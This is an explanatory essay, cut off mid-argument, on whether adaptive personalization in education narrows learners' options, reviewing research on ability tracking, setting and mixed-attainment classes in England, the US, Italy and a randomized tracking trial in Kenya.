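# Whether adaptive personalization serves learners' long-term interests or narrows them

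## What adapting to a learner's level means, and how to judge it

Adaptive personalization in education means estimating what a learner can do and choosing material to fit the estimate. Software can do this question by question. Schools have long done it more coarsely, by sorting pupils into classes by their results. In the United States, this sorting has been common since standardized testing spread in the early twentieth century, according to *Are teachers meeting students' needs in untracked science classrooms?*, a study of American schools. *Adaptive Learning*, an overview from the engineers' professional association IEEE, traces the software to the intelligent tutoring systems of the 1970s. The newest related tools are AI tutors that can reword an explanation for an individual learner.

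Both versions assume that pupils learn little from work they have already mastered or cannot begin. Both also raise the worry that a pupil with a low estimate will get easier work, cover less, and so earn a low estimate the next time. Researchers have had decades to study pupils whom schools sorted by level, following them into later courses and sometimes into jobs. No comparable record exists yet for AI tutors, so the school evidence is worth reading closely, as long as we know which features of sorting carry over to software.

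### Four arrangements

A learner's measured level is a school's or program's estimate, based on tests or past answers, of what the learner can do now. *Setting and streaming*, a guide from the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that reviews evidence on teaching, uses "attainment" rather than "ability" because schools generally group pupils by current performance. A girl who missed half a year through illness may have a low measured level without lacking talent.

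Tracking means sorting pupils into different classes, courses or schools by measured level. American high schools mostly do it course by course. One student takes Advanced Placement biology, which is pitched at college level, and another takes remedial science, but both may take the same music class. Germany and Italy sort pupils into separate schools, so a placement there changes several things at once. *Ability grouping in German secondary schools* describes academic and non-academic schools whose pupils differ in social background as well as performance. *Track placement, school environments, and achievement gaps*, on Italy, lists staffing, resources and the supply of demanding work among the things that may also differ.

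Setting, the English form of tracking, puts pupils in separate classes by attainment in a single subject, so a twelve-year-old can be in the top set for mathematics and the bottom set for French. Streaming, a broader form of tracking, keeps a pupil in one group for all or most subjects. John Jerrim, a professor of education and social statistics quoted in the teachers' magazine Tes, wrote in 2019 that almost every secondary school in England sets or streams for mathematics.

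In mixed-attainment teaching, pupils of all measured levels share a class. The Education Endowment Foundation's test for schools joining one of its studies was that the range of prior attainment in each class should resemble the range in the whole year group. So a school with 150 pupils and five mathematics classes would give each class its share of the strongest and weakest pupils, and all five would study ratios in the same week. Some schools that teach this way still run a separate "nurture group" for the lowest attainers.

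*The Student Grouping Study* (Hodgen, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports that in two earlier trials some schools confused setting with streaming, and others confused mixed-attainment teaching with setting into only a few levels. A study's label may therefore not match what its pupils experienced.

An adaptive system is software that changes the difficulty, order or explanation of material according to a learner's measured level. Ohio State's *Adaptive learning*, a glossary entry for teaching staff, describes courses that direct students to particular materials based on their assessment results. Some programs also adjust the assessment. Montclair State University explains that the questions get harder as a student answers correctly and easier when the student struggles. For example, two pupils in the same class might use the same algebra program. One solves four equations in a row and moves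 on to equations with the unknown on both sides, while the other misses two, gets a hint and returns to one-step equations.

Level matching, which the program did for both pupils, means giving a learner material close to their measured level, whether a person or software delivers it. The alternative is grade-level material, the curriculum set for a pupil's school year regardless of measured level. A ten-year-old who calculates like a typical eight-year-old would get third-grade arithmetic under level matching. With grade-level material, the same child would get fifth-grade fractions and as much help as the teacher can provide. Much of the dispute over personalization is about which of the two such a child should get.

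Level matching does not require separate classes. *What One Hundred Years of Research Says About the Effects of Ability Grouping* (Steenbergen-Hu, Makel and Olszewski-Kubilius, 2016) distinguishes between-class grouping, within-class grouping, cross-grade grouping for a single subject, and special programs for gifted pupils. Within-class grouping is the closest thing in ordinary schooling to adaptive software. The Education Endowment Foundation describes it as seating pupils of similar attainment together, for instance at particular tables, while keeping them in their usual class.

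### Reading an effect size

Studies of all these arrangements report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. The effect size is a simple ratio:

effect size = (average score with the intervention − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If pupils who used a program average 102 on a test, similar pupils without it average 99, and the standard deviation (SD) is 15, the effect is 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2 SD. A gain of 0.25 SD moves a middle-ranked pupil from about the 50th to the 60th percentile. The same gain moves a pupil at the 5th percentile only to about the 8th, because there are fewer pupils in that range to overtake.

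A gain can look larger just because the pupils tested have similar scores. If researchers test only a top set, where the SD is 10, the same three-point gain comes out as 0.3 SD, though nobody has learned any more. Tracking produces such narrow groups, so comparisons between a study of one set and a study of a whole country need care.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed calling an effect of 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, points out that these cut-offs came from social psychology experiments done more than fifty years ago, mostly on American students. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, argued that effects small by Cohen's standards are large compared with what most interventions in real schools achieve. The median effect was 0.10 SD in the randomized trials that Kraft collected from high-income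 countries. Kraft proposed calling anything under 0.05 small and anything over 0.20 large, which makes 0.25 SD a large effect.

English reports often convert SDs into months of progress, but the conversion is rough. In the report by Hodgen and colleagues, a difference of 0.05 SD counts as one month and 0.04 SD counts as none.

### Gain, gap and access

People who argue about personalization often answer different questions. One is whether the learner achieves more than they would have otherwise. Another is whether the achievement gap changes, which is the difference in attainment between two groups, such as initially high and low scorers. A third is about access, or whether the learner can still reach harder material and later choices.

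Suppose a program raises a strong pupil's score by 0.3 SD and a weak pupil's by 0.2 SD. Both pupils gain, but the gap between them grows by 0.1 SD, so it would be accurate to report either rising attainment or widening inequality. If instead the strong pupil loses 0.1 SD and the weak pupil's score doesn't change, the gap shrinks by 0.1 SD even though nobody has gained. The second case resembles what Hodgen and colleagues found in English mathematics classes, where there was some evidence of a smaller gap under mixed-attainment teaching, largely because high attainers made less progress.

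Ceci and Papierno (2005) observed in *The rhetoric and reality of gap closing* that many interventions in different fields widen the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged young people once all of them can take part. So a wider gap is poor evidence by itself that a program harmed anyone.

It may still disadvantage the weaker pupil. *More on Positional Goods* (Brighouse, 2004), summarizing work by Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, defines positional goods as those whose value to their holders depends on how much they have relative to others. University places are an example. If they go to the top fifth of applicants, a pupil who gains 0.2 SD while competitors gain 0.3 SD knows more than before but has a worse chance of admission. Being able to read a tenancy agreement, by contrast, is just as useful when a neighbour reads better. Brighouse and Swift argue that the positional side of education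 gives a qualified case for "leveling down", or limiting provision at the top. *Educational Justice, Epistemic Justice, and Leveling Down* (Kotzee, 2013) replies that this argument fails on its own terms and distracts from the value education has regardless of rank.

*Educational Goods* (Brighouse, Ladd and colleagues, 2020) keeps these judgements apart by distinguishing equality, adequacy (everyone reaches some sufficient level) and benefit to those with the worst prospects. Gains of 0.3 SD for the stronger pupil and 0.2 SD for the weaker one reduce equality. They still benefit the pupil with the worse prospects, unless that pupil's loss of relative position outweighs the added knowledge. Adequacy depends on whether 0.2 SD was enough to bring the weaker pupil up to the sufficient level, which the effect sizes don't show.

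A program can raise a pupil's scores while limiting which courses the pupil can take later. For example, the weak pupil might gain 0.2 SD by practising arithmetic in a program that never reaches the units leading to algebra, at a school that opens its algebra course only to pupils who have covered those units. An arithmetic test would show the gain but not the lost access to algebra. Conversely, a pupil who struggles through grade-level material may score lower this year but remain eligible for algebra.

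Steenbergen-Hu and colleagues define ability grouping to exclude permanent placements that restrict a student's graduation, destination or career. This definition is sensible for a study of achievement, but it means that their near-zero average for between-class grouping is evidence about gain and gap, and provides little evidence about access.

### What a learner's long-term interest could be

Long-term welfare here means what a learner gains later. Researchers can measure several parts of it by testing retained knowledge months after the teaching stopped and unaided competence with the hints switched off. School transcripts show which courses a pupil went on to take, and tax or survey records show earnings. All of these take time or trouble to collect. Engagement (time spent, return visits, items completed) and the share of answers a pupil gets right inside the program can be measured the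 same day. Developers and schools therefore rely on proxies, which they measure and optimize in place of long-term welfare.

Even the later measures are incomplete. Brighouse and colleagues name six capacities that education should build: economic productivity, personal autonomy, democratic competence, healthy personal relations, regard for others as moral equals, and personal fulfilment. Earnings mainly reflect economic productivity. Brighouse and colleagues also warn that focusing heavily on test performance may mean neglecting capacities such as autonomy.

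The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the concern about closed-off choices its best-known form in a 1980 essay, "The Child's Right to an Open Future". Feinberg argued that some rights belong to adults because only adults can exercise them, but that these rights can be violated while the person is still a child. A two-month-old cannot walk, but someone who injures the infant's legs takes away that person's freedom to walk as an adult. Feinberg called these rights "rights-in-trust" and applied the idea to education, arguing that schooling that "renders a child fit for only one way of life" closes off the others.

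Feinberg's test case was *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents withdraw their children from school after the eighth grade. Feinberg accepted the result because he thought two more years of school would make only a minor difference to the children's interests. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, objects that the ninth and tenth grades lead to the eleventh and twelfth, and those to college, so a pupil who leaves may never return to that path. The same objection applies to skipped units in a mathematics course, where missing a small amount of material can close off many later options.

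*The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum, 2014) shows that Feinberg's argument for this right, if it works at all, requires keeping open as many options as is feasible, and that this demands too much. Suppose a mother takes a job in another city, where her son's new school is adequate but teaches one fewer foreign language and offers no music. He has lost some options, but it is hard to believe that she has violated his rights. Specialization raises the same difficulty, since nobody can prepare equally for the violin, medicine and professional football. Millum finds a more moderate duty to leave a child some reasonable range of options plausible, but sees nothing in Feinberg's essay that determines which options belong in that range. *No right to an open future* (Millum, 2025) concludes that the child's interests and other uncontroversial rights already support every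 justified claim made under this right.

That seems right, and it makes the idea easier to use. Without appealing to a special right, we can ask how many options a placement closes off, how early, who chose it, and how likely it is to be reversed. A seventeen-year-old who drops chemistry to specialize in history knows roughly what she is giving up. An eleven-year-old whose program skips the units before algebra has made no such choice, and quite possibly neither the child nor the parents know there was one to make.

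### What software shares with tracking

Hodgen and colleagues expected grouping to affect pupils through the content and time they get, the quality of their teachers, the size of their classes, and the labels they are given. Adaptive software in an ordinary classroom changes the content directly but may leave the rest unchanged. The timing also differs, since schools typically group pupils for a year based on the previous year's results, though the Education Endowment Foundation notes that some move pupils between sets sooner.

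| Feature | Tracking | Adaptive software |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated level | Comes from tests, grades or teachers' judgement; decides the class, course or school | Comes mostly from answers inside the program; decides the next item or unit |
| Matched material | One pace and curriculum for the whole group | A separate selection for each learner |
| Peers | Classmates of similar measured level | The same classmates as before, if pupils use it in their usual class |
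| Teachers | Can differ from group to group | The same teacher, with some explaining left to the program |
| Visible label | A set number, course title or school name that others can see | A level inside the program, which classmates may never see |
| Frequency of reassessment | Often yearly | As often as every answer |
| Objective optimized | Usually no explicit formula; the aim is a narrower range of attainment in each class | Where there is one, a quantity the developer picks, such as correct answers, skills mastered or time spent |

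Tracking and adaptive software both estimate a learner's level and match material to it. The analogy can fail on the differences listed in the other rows. If low-track pupils lose out mainly because of their teachers, classmates and labels, software could match material to level without doing the same damage. If they lose out because the material itself is thinner, software can reproduce the problem for one pupil at a time, without a visible set number to alert a parent.

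## What research on ability tracking has found overall

Most large reviews have found that sorting pupils into separate classes by measured level has little effect on how much they learn on average. Reviewers disagree about whether sorting widens gaps between pupils, partly because they have defined tracking and inequality differently. The newest large study, from England, found that strong pupils learned somewhat more mathematics in separate classes, while weak pupils did about as well either way.

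### A century of grouping studies

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies of the same question. Steenbergen-Hu and colleagues pooled 13 meta-analyses of ability grouping, which covered studies from the 1920s to the 1990s.

| Arrangement | How it works | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Between-class grouping | Pupils in one grade go to high, average or low classes | 0.04 to 0.06 |
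| Within-class grouping | The teacher splits a class into small groups by level | 0.19 to 0.30 |
| Cross-grade subject grouping | Pupils from several grades learn one subject together | 0.26 |
| Special grouping for the gifted | Selected pupils attend honors or pull-out programs | 0.37 |

Steenbergen-Hu and colleagues concluded that pupils did not benefit from between-class grouping, the arrangement closest to tracking. An effect of 0.05 SD would move a middle-ranked pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Cross-grade grouping had better results. In its best-known form, the Joplin Plan, schools regroup pupils from different grades for reading, so a nine-year-old and an eleven-year-old who read equally well can share a lesson.

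The results give some support to the idea that matching pupils to material works as long as they aren't fixed in a class, but they don't isolate the effect of matching. One of the contributing meta-analyses, by Lou and colleagues in 1996, included comparisons of small groups with no grouping at all, so part of the within-class gain may come from working in a small group, whatever the level of its members. Similarly, gifted programs usually change pupils' curriculum as well as their classmates.

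Steenbergen-Hu and colleagues also found that effects did not differ between pupils of high, medium and low ability, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. One of the meta-analyses they pooled, by Kulik and Kulik (1982), based its figure for low-ability pupils on four studies, compared with 33 for the middle group. The pooling was also rough. Only four of the 66 average effects came with a standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's precision, so Steenbergen-Hu and colleagues gave the others the average of those four. As a result, a meta-analysis of 28 studies counted about as much as one of 78.

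The original studies also have problems. Hodgen, Taylor and colleagues (2022) point out in *The achievement gap* that the studies of between-class grouping were nearly all American, that most dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and that none was newer than 1991. The researchers did not adjust their statistics for pupils in one class sharing a teacher, which makes the results look more precise than they are. Many of the schools had probably changed the curriculum or trained their teachers at the same time, so grouping may not have caused all of the effects, good or bad.

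The evidence for between-class grouping remains weak even when restricted to randomized trials. When Steenbergen-Hu and colleagues pooled the five trials they could obtain in full, the average effect rose to 0.15 SD in favor of grouping. But four of those trials took place in a single school each, and the fifth in four schools.

### Comparing whole school systems

Terrin and Triventi (2023), in *The Effect of School Tracking on Student Achievement and Inequality*, pooled 53 analyses from 2000 to 2021 of tracking as a feature of whole education systems, whether the system sorts pupils into separate schools or separate classes. The average effect on achievement was −0.063 SD, which was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily produce a figure of that size if tracking made no difference. The effect on inequality was 0.117, which was significant.

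The inequality figure is a standardized measure of how strongly tracking is associated with unequal results across the pooled analyses. It does not mean that weak pupils lost 0.117 SD.

Comparing countries is difficult because Germany and Finland, for example, differ in much more than the age at which they sort pupils. In *Does Educational Tracking Affect Performance and Inequality?*, Hanushek and Woessmann (2006) addressed this by using primary school results as a baseline. If the spread of scores grew by ten points between primary and secondary school in a country that sorts early, and by four points in a country that doesn't, they would attribute the extra six points to early tracking, assuming the spread would otherwise have grown equally in both. According to a 2022 summary by Hodgen and colleagues, gaps tended to widen more in the early-sorting systems, and average scores may have fallen.

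In *Early tracking and different types of inequalities in achievement*, Strello, Strietholt and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 21 rounds of international tests from 75 countries and regions. They found strong evidence that early tracking widens the achievement gap between pupils from richer and poorer families. The effect on the overall spread of scores was smaller, and they found no evidence of a gain in average performance. Their estimates varied considerably between datasets because even a large international test covers only a few dozen countries, so a finding from any single round, including the 2006 result, deserves less confidence.

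### Why the reviews seem to conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between the two big syntheses over whether tracking harms weak pupils comes from what each included in its average. Steenbergen-Hu and colleagues left out permanent placements that restrict a pupil's later path, while Terrin and Triventi included systems that send children to academic or vocational schools, which restrict later paths by design.

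Families also have more influence over placement in separate schools. In Italy, where families choose the type of school, Terrin and Triventi explain that poorer parents may pick a vocational school for a child with good grades, while richer parents of a similar child pick the academic one. In parts of Germany, teachers' recommendations determine the placement, and they can favor children from better-off homes. Family background has much less room to affect an American pupil's place in a reading group. So sorting pupils into separate schools can make family background matter more, even if regrouping them within a school hardly changes average learning.

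"Inequality" also has two meanings in this literature. It can mean the spread of scores or how closely scores follow family background. Suppose two pupils from rich families score 90 and 110, and two from poor families do the same. If a reform moves the scores in each pair to 80 and 120, the spread doubles, but scores remain unrelated to family background. If the reform instead moves both rich pupils to 110 and both poor pupils to 90, the spread stays the same, but background now predicts scores perfectly. Terrin and Triventi's 0.117 combines estimates of both kinds.

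Results for high and low attainers also vary with the mix of grouping arrangements studied. The Education Endowment Foundation's Toolkit, an online summary of evidence for teachers, covered 58 studies of setting and streaming when last updated in 2021. According to the Research Schools Network's *To set or not to set that is the question*, the Toolkit showed an overall effect of zero months of progress, with high attainers gaining one month and low attainers losing three. Steenbergen-Hu and colleagues found no such split. The Toolkit figure includes streaming, which could harm low attainers more than regrouping for a single subject.

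Antonovics, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Patterns, Determinants, and Consequences of Ability Tracking*, used Texas administrative records from 2011 to 2019 to measure how far schools separated pupils in grades 4 to 8 by their earlier scores. High-achieving pupils moved up the score distribution more where schools tracked more, and low-achieving pupils did not move down. This suggests that tracking widens the gap by raising high achievers' scores. However, schools decide for themselves how much to track, so those that track heavily may differ in other ways that help strong pupils.

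### England's Student Grouping Study

In the English study, Hodgen and colleagues compared 28 secondary schools that taught mathematics in mixed-attainment classes with 69 that used sets, one kind of tracking. They followed pupils from September 2022, when they started secondary school at eleven, to July 2024.

Researchers did not assign the schools to a grouping method. Randomized evidence on tracking is rare, and the best-known trial took place in Kenya. Hodgen said in Tes' *Why mixed-ability teaching is down, but not out* (2026) that schools find it hard to change their grouping. In an earlier pilot trial of mixed-attainment teaching by Hodgen's team, some schools that had agreed to mix their classes went back to setting in the second year.

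So the researchers matched schools instead. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each school was to teach in mixed-attainment classes, based mainly on its pupils' earlier attainment. For each mixed-attainment school, they listed 25 schools with similar estimates and invited those that used sets. They approached 800 schools and 80 agreed. When comparing results, they also adjusted for each pupil's score in the national mathematics tests at the end of primary school, eligibility for free school meals (England's usual marker of disadvantage), and other features of pupils and schools.

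The table shows how pupils in mixed-attainment schools did on a mathematics test at the end of the second year, relative to similar pupils in schools with sets. Low, middle and high attainers are the bottom, middle and top thirds by primary school score. The 95% confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Pupils | Number analysed | Effect of mixed-attainment classes (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
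|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14,877 | −0.05 | −0.14 to 0.03 |
| Low attainers | 4,378 | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.13 |
| Middle attainers | 5,360 | −0.04 | −0.13 to 0.05 |
| High attainers | 5,139 | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.03 |
| Eligible for free school meals | 2,883 | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.10 |

Only the interval for high attainers excludes zero. In mixed-attainment schools, they made 0.14 SD less progress than their counterparts in schools with sets, a difference the researchers convert to two months. This is larger than the median effect of 0.10 SD in Kraft's collection of education trials. In the Tes interview, Becky Taylor, who led the study with Hodgen, stressed that the high attainers' scores had not gone down. The gap between high and low attainers was 0.18 SD smaller in the mixed-attainment schools (interval 0.10 to 0.26).

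For low attainers, the interval runs from a small benefit from sets to a gain of 0.13 SD from mixed classes, almost as much as the high attainers lost in those classes. The result therefore doesn't rule out that setting harmed low attainers, though it is often reported as if it did.

One of the researchers' checks fits the main result less well than they suggest. They estimated the effect of mixed classes at different points in the distribution of final scores, and describe the pattern as similar. But the estimates are nearly flat, at −0.05 SD at the 10th percentile, −0.03 in the middle and −0.05 at the 90th. This method ranks pupils by their final scores rather than their starting scores, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the main result. Still, it gives no sign that mixed classes narrowed the overall spread of scores.

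Low attainers in mixed-attainment schools reported less confidence in mathematics than those in schools with sets, by 0.19 SD (interval 0.10 to 0.27), and less general confidence, by 0.13 SD (0.04 to 0.23). This surprised the researchers, who had expected low attainers to feel better about mathematics in mixed classes, away from the stigma of a bottom set. For all pupils together, the differences in confidence were about 0.06 SD and narrowly missed significance.

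One head of mathematics suggested that this was because weaker pupils in a mixed class keep watching others succeed. The surveys offer some support for that explanation. In mixed-attainment schools, 44% of low attainers felt comfortable talking about their mistakes in class, compared with 49% in schools with sets. However, the confidence figures for mathematics cover only about half of the low attainers who took the final test.

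The researchers also asked pupils about their future plans, which are slightly relevant to access to later courses. In mixed-attainment schools, 62% said they needed mathematics for what they wanted to study later, compared with 64% in schools with sets. Grouping seems to have made little difference to these intentions, though what pupils intend at thirteen may differ from the courses they eventually choose.

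Observers who visited 12 of the schools saw a possible reason for the high attainers' slower progress. Lessons in mixed classes moved at about the pace of a bottom set. Teachers gave strong pupils extra problems when they finished early, but these often had little to do with the lesson, and the observers never saw a class discuss them. Top sets went faster, although some of this faster teaching prepared eleven-year-olds for GCSEs, the national exams pupils take at sixteen.

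Hodgen and colleagues think national policy contributed. England has promoted an approach called Teaching for Mastery, which aims to get the whole class through the basic content and gives some pupils greater depth. They found lessons slower and less varied than those they had observed before the approach spread. If this explanation is right, high attainers lost out because the work was too easy, and a mixed class with harder work for them might have avoided the loss. The researchers found no evidence that content coverage or teaching quality, as pupils reported them in surveys, explained the effects, but they doubt that their survey questions measured either one well.

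### The dispute over the English result

Newspapers reported the study as a victory for setting, and several education researchers objected. Marks (2026), in *Does the Student Grouping Study really support a call to back setting?*, starts with the report's headline figure of "one month's less progress" in mixed classes. The interval around that effect (−0.05 SD) includes zero, the funder rates the finding's security as low to moderate, and almost 30% of pupils dropped out before the final analysis. Marks is right that the overall average can't justify a change of policy. But she does not discuss the result for high attainers, which is larger and statistically significant, so the objection about significance does not apply to it.

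Dropout could have biased that result if different kinds of pupils had left the two groups. It was 25% in mixed-attainment schools and 32% in schools with sets. But the pupils who remained had almost identical average scores from primary school, 77.0 and 77.2 out of 110, so the groups at least started level on prior attainment, the measure that matters most here.

Yarker (2026), in *Stretch and challenge?*, questions whether the schools were comparable. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, had judged that 15% of the mixed-attainment schools required improvement, compared with 3% of the others. The mixed-attainment schools also had more pupils on free school meals and more who spoke English as an additional language. The analysis adjusted for all three differences, but researchers can adjust only for what they can measure, and Hodgen and colleagues concede that the Ofsted ratings may point to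 weaker teaching in the mixed-attainment group. Weaker teaching would make mixed classes look worse than they are, but it would not easily explain why only the high attainers fell behind, unless it harms them more than it harms other pupils.

Another of Marks's objections concerns the result for low attainers. About 40% of the mixed-attainment schools taught their weakest pupils in a separate nurture group, a form of bottom set, but these pupils still counted as part of the mixed-attainment sample. If separate classes do hurt the weakest pupils, this overlap would hide some of the harm.

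Marks's larger argument is that mixed-attainment teaching, the study's alternative to setting, never got a fair trial. Few English schools teach mathematics in mixed classes for two full years, and the ones that do are still subject to league tables, exams and curriculum plans designed around sets. In most lessons in both groups, the teacher led the whole class through the same tasks. Taylor recalled in the Tes interview that only two of 47 observed lessons included any meaningful small-group work. The study therefore doesn't show how well mixed-attainment teaching could work with methods designed for it. It does indicate roughly what a head teacher can expect from mixed classes as English schools now run them, which is the narrower question many schools face.

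Kirby (2026), in *Rendered invisible*, argues that test scores miss what setting does to children. Kirby spent time in a class of five- and six-year-olds whose mathematics groups were named after shapes, from rectangle at the top to circle at the bottom. The children quickly learned where they ranked. Those in lower groups worked hard to seem clever, and even those at the top could struggle with questions that had no correct answer. These observations are plausible, and a mathematics test would not detect them, but Kirby had no mixed class for comparison. The English study did compare some outcomes beyond test scores. Low attainers, at least, were more self-confident in sets, and plans for later study barely differed between sets and mixed classes.

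The researchers have been more cautious than the coverage. Hodgen told Tes that schools should not rush to change, and that they can do either kind of grouping well or badly. Because the study covered only established practices, it does not show what happens to pupils while a school switches from one to the other. In *Why a new EEF study should not stop debates on setting*, Francis (2026), who heads the Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that funded the study, added that it covers one subject and that results may differ in other subjects and age groups. In *High-attaining maths pupils make more progress when grouped by attainment*, the charity asks schools with mixed classes to stretch high attainers, and those with sets to share out specialist teachers and let pupils move between groups, but it does not tell schools to adopt sets.

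### What the same team had found before

The same group's earlier results, published in 2022, seemed worse for setting. Hodgen and colleagues studied 2,944 pupils in 76 English schools, all of which used sets. They compared pupils who had similar scores at the end of primary school but were placed in different sets. After two years, pupils in the top set were about 0.10 SD ahead of similar pupils in middle sets in mathematics, and almost 0.3 SD ahead in English.

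The evidence that bottom sets harmed pupils was weaker. In mathematics, bottom-set pupils finished less than 0.05 SD behind similar pupils in middle sets, and the difference was not significant in any version of the analysis. In English, the gap ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 SD depending on how the researchers handled missing data, and it was significant in only some versions.

That study included no mixed-attainment schools, so it could show that sets pulled similar pupils apart, but not whether top-set pupils had gained or the others had lost compared with what they would have learned together. The 2026 results supply that comparison for mathematics and suggest that most of the widening came from gains at the top. Nobody has run an equivalent comparison for English, where the gap between sets widened nearly three times as much, so it would be risky to assume that low attainers are equally unaffected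 there.

The 2022 paper also grouped pupils by set, while the 2026 report grouped them by test scores. These groupings overlap only partly, because schools place some high scorers in middle sets. Hodgen and colleagues noted in 2022 that their results show a benefit for pupils whom schools place in top sets, which is not the same as a benefit for high attainers. An older study of 45 English schools, by Ireson and colleagues, similarly found that setting made no overall difference to exam results at sixteen, but that pupils with equal earlier scores did better if they were in a higher set. Placing pupils in too low a set can therefore harm their results. Earlier research that the team cites found that English schools were more likely to do this to pupils from disadvantaged families.

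## Why tracking helps in some schools and not in others

Tracking changes how closely lessons match a pupil's level, who the pupil's classmates are, and often who the teacher is. It also places the pupil in a group with a recognizable rank, which may affect what teachers expect and what the pupil believes. These four influences can work against each other, so a near-zero average effect, like the one for between-class grouping, could mean that all four are weak or that strong ones cancel out.

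### A model of the channels

Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2010), in *Peer Effects, Teacher Incentives, and the Impact of Tracking*, set out a model that separates most of these influences, and tested it in Kenya. In the model, a pupil's score at the end of a program is:

final score = starting score + f(classmates' average starting score) + g(teacher's effort) × h(distance between the pupil's starting score and the level taught) + chance

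The term f covers what pupils gain directly from one another. The term g rises with the teacher's effort, but with diminishing returns. The term h is largest when the teacher aims at the pupil's level. It shrinks as the lesson moves above or below that level, and beyond a certain distance it is zero, so the pupil learns nothing from the lesson. Chance stands for everything else that affects the pupil or the class, and the model has no separate term for labels.

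Because effort multiplies matching, a perfectly pitched lesson is worth nothing if the teacher is absent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lesson aimed exactly at a pupil's level adds 10 points. Each point between the pupil's level and the level the teacher aims at takes away half a point, so a pupil 20 or more points away gains nothing. A girl who starts at 40 is in a mixed class whose teacher aims at 65, so she learns nothing from the teaching. Her school then introduces tracking, and the teacher of the lower class aims at 40. She gains 10 points from the lessons but loses 3 because her classmates are weaker, so she is 7 points better off. If the new teacher is often absent and this halves what she gains from the lessons, she is only 2 points better off. If the teacher of the mixed class had already been aiming at 40, with the same effort as the new teacher, tracking would leave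 her 3 points worse off.

The level at which teachers pitch their lessons depends on what they are rewarded for. In Kenya, teachers' incentives come mainly from an exam at the end of eighth grade, and many weaker pupils drop out before they reach it. Under the model, teachers of a mixed class aim above the middle if they gain most from high scores, at the middle if they gain equally from every pupil's progress, and below it if they gain most from helping the weakest.

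### The Kenyan trial

In 2005, 140 primary schools in western Kenya received money to hire an extra first-grade teacher. Of these, 121 had a single first-grade class, which they split into two of similar size. In 60 of the 121, picked at random, the top half of pupils by school exam results went to one class and the bottom half to the other. The remaining 61 schools split their pupils at random. A random draw also decided which teacher took which class, so the lower-scoring classes did not systematically get worse teachers.

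After 18 months, pupils in the tracked schools scored 0.14 SD higher on a test of mathematics and language. This raw difference has a standard error of 0.08 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Adjusting for starting scores and other characteristics raises it to 0.18 SD, which is significant. Pupils from the top half gained 0.19 SD and those from the bottom half 0.16 SD.

A year after the program ended, when nearly all the pupils were back in single classes, those from the tracked schools were still 0.16 SD ahead, but for the bottom quarter the lead was no longer statistically significant.

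If tracking only changed pupils' classmates, and stronger classmates always helped, the bottom half would have done worse. They gained, so something else about the lower-track classes must have helped them.

### Pupils on either side of the line

The pupils in the middle of the ranking provide a closer test. In a first grade of 80 pupils, the pupil ranked 40th would join the top class as its weakest member, and the pupil ranked 41st would join the bottom class as its strongest. The two start out almost equal, but the 40th pupil's classmates have starting scores about 1.6 SD higher, on average, than the 41st pupil's classmates.

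We can work out roughly how far apart they should finish if only classmates mattered. In the schools that split pupils at random, some classes happened to be stronger than others. From these differences, Duflo and colleagues estimated that having classmates who score 1 SD higher raises a pupil's own score by about 0.45 SD. By the end of the trial, the two sets of classmates in tracked schools were about 0.76 SD apart, so at that rate the 40th pupil should finish about 0.34 SD ahead.

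Pupils just above and just below the line scored about the same. The main estimate is consistent with an advantage of up to roughly 0.16 SD from being in the top class, but not with one of 0.34. Both groups also did better than similar pupils in untracked schools, so something in the bottom class made up for the weaker classmates. Greater teacher effort is an unlikely explanation, because unannounced visitors found teachers in the bottom classes at work less often than those in the top classes. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the explanation was the level of the lessons. If teachers tend to teach at a high level for their class, lessons in the bottom class are closer to a middle pupil's level than lessons in the top class.

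The comparison can't fully separate the effect of matching from that of rank, since the 41st pupil also became the best in the class. Pupils judge themselves against those around them, so the same child is likely to feel more capable among weaker classmates, which psychologists call the big-fish-little-pond effect. If feeling capable helps children learn, rank could explain part of the result. Heather Antecol and co-authors found some support for this idea in disadvantaged primary schools. Explanations in which pupils suffer from comparison with stronger classmates fitted their evidence better than the view that stronger classmates always help.

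Duflo and colleagues also had no direct record of what the teachers taught. In mathematics, pupils in the bottom half gained most on the easiest questions, and those in the top half gained most on the harder ones. This fits the idea that teachers adjusted their lessons. But any successful program might produce the same pattern, because strong pupils already know the easy material.

### Sorting without matching

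Universities provide a contrast because they can sort students into dormitories without changing what lecturers teach. *Academic Peer Effects with Different Group Assignment Policies* (Garlick, 2018) compares students whom a South African university sorted into dormitories by their scores with students it placed at random. Sorting had little effect on high scorers but lowered the grades of low scorers, who lost their stronger peers without getting better-matched teaching.

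Placing strong students beside weak ones doesn't necessarily help the weak ones. Carrell, Sacerdote and West, in *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy*, used past data from the US Air Force Academy to design peer groups that should have helped the weakest new students. Those students did worse than similar students outside the designed groups. Within the designed groups, students avoided the peers they were supposed to mix with and formed smaller groups with people like themselves.

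### Where the teacher was already aiming

In Kenya, low-scoring pupils gained from tracking when their teachers were new hires on short contracts, but not when they were civil servants. The contract teachers had good reason to impress, and unannounced visitors found them in class and teaching 74% of the time, compared with 45% for the civil-service teachers, who had secure jobs. Civil-service teachers spent more time teaching when they had the top class, but no more than usual when they had the bottom one.

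*Heterogeneous treatment effects in the low track* (Cummins, 2017) re-analysed the data and found that tracking could harm pupils taught by civil-service teachers. Among low-track pupils with these teachers, the highest scorers at the end of the trial scored well below comparable pupils in untracked classes. The main finding, that pupils at every level gained, therefore averages two quite different kinds of low-track class.

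Duflo and colleagues also described where they would expect the opposite result. If a school system rewards teachers for helping the weakest pupils, and teachers have little room to work harder, tracking could help strong pupils a lot. Weak pupils might gain nothing or do worse, since they would lose their stronger classmates without getting better-matched lessons.

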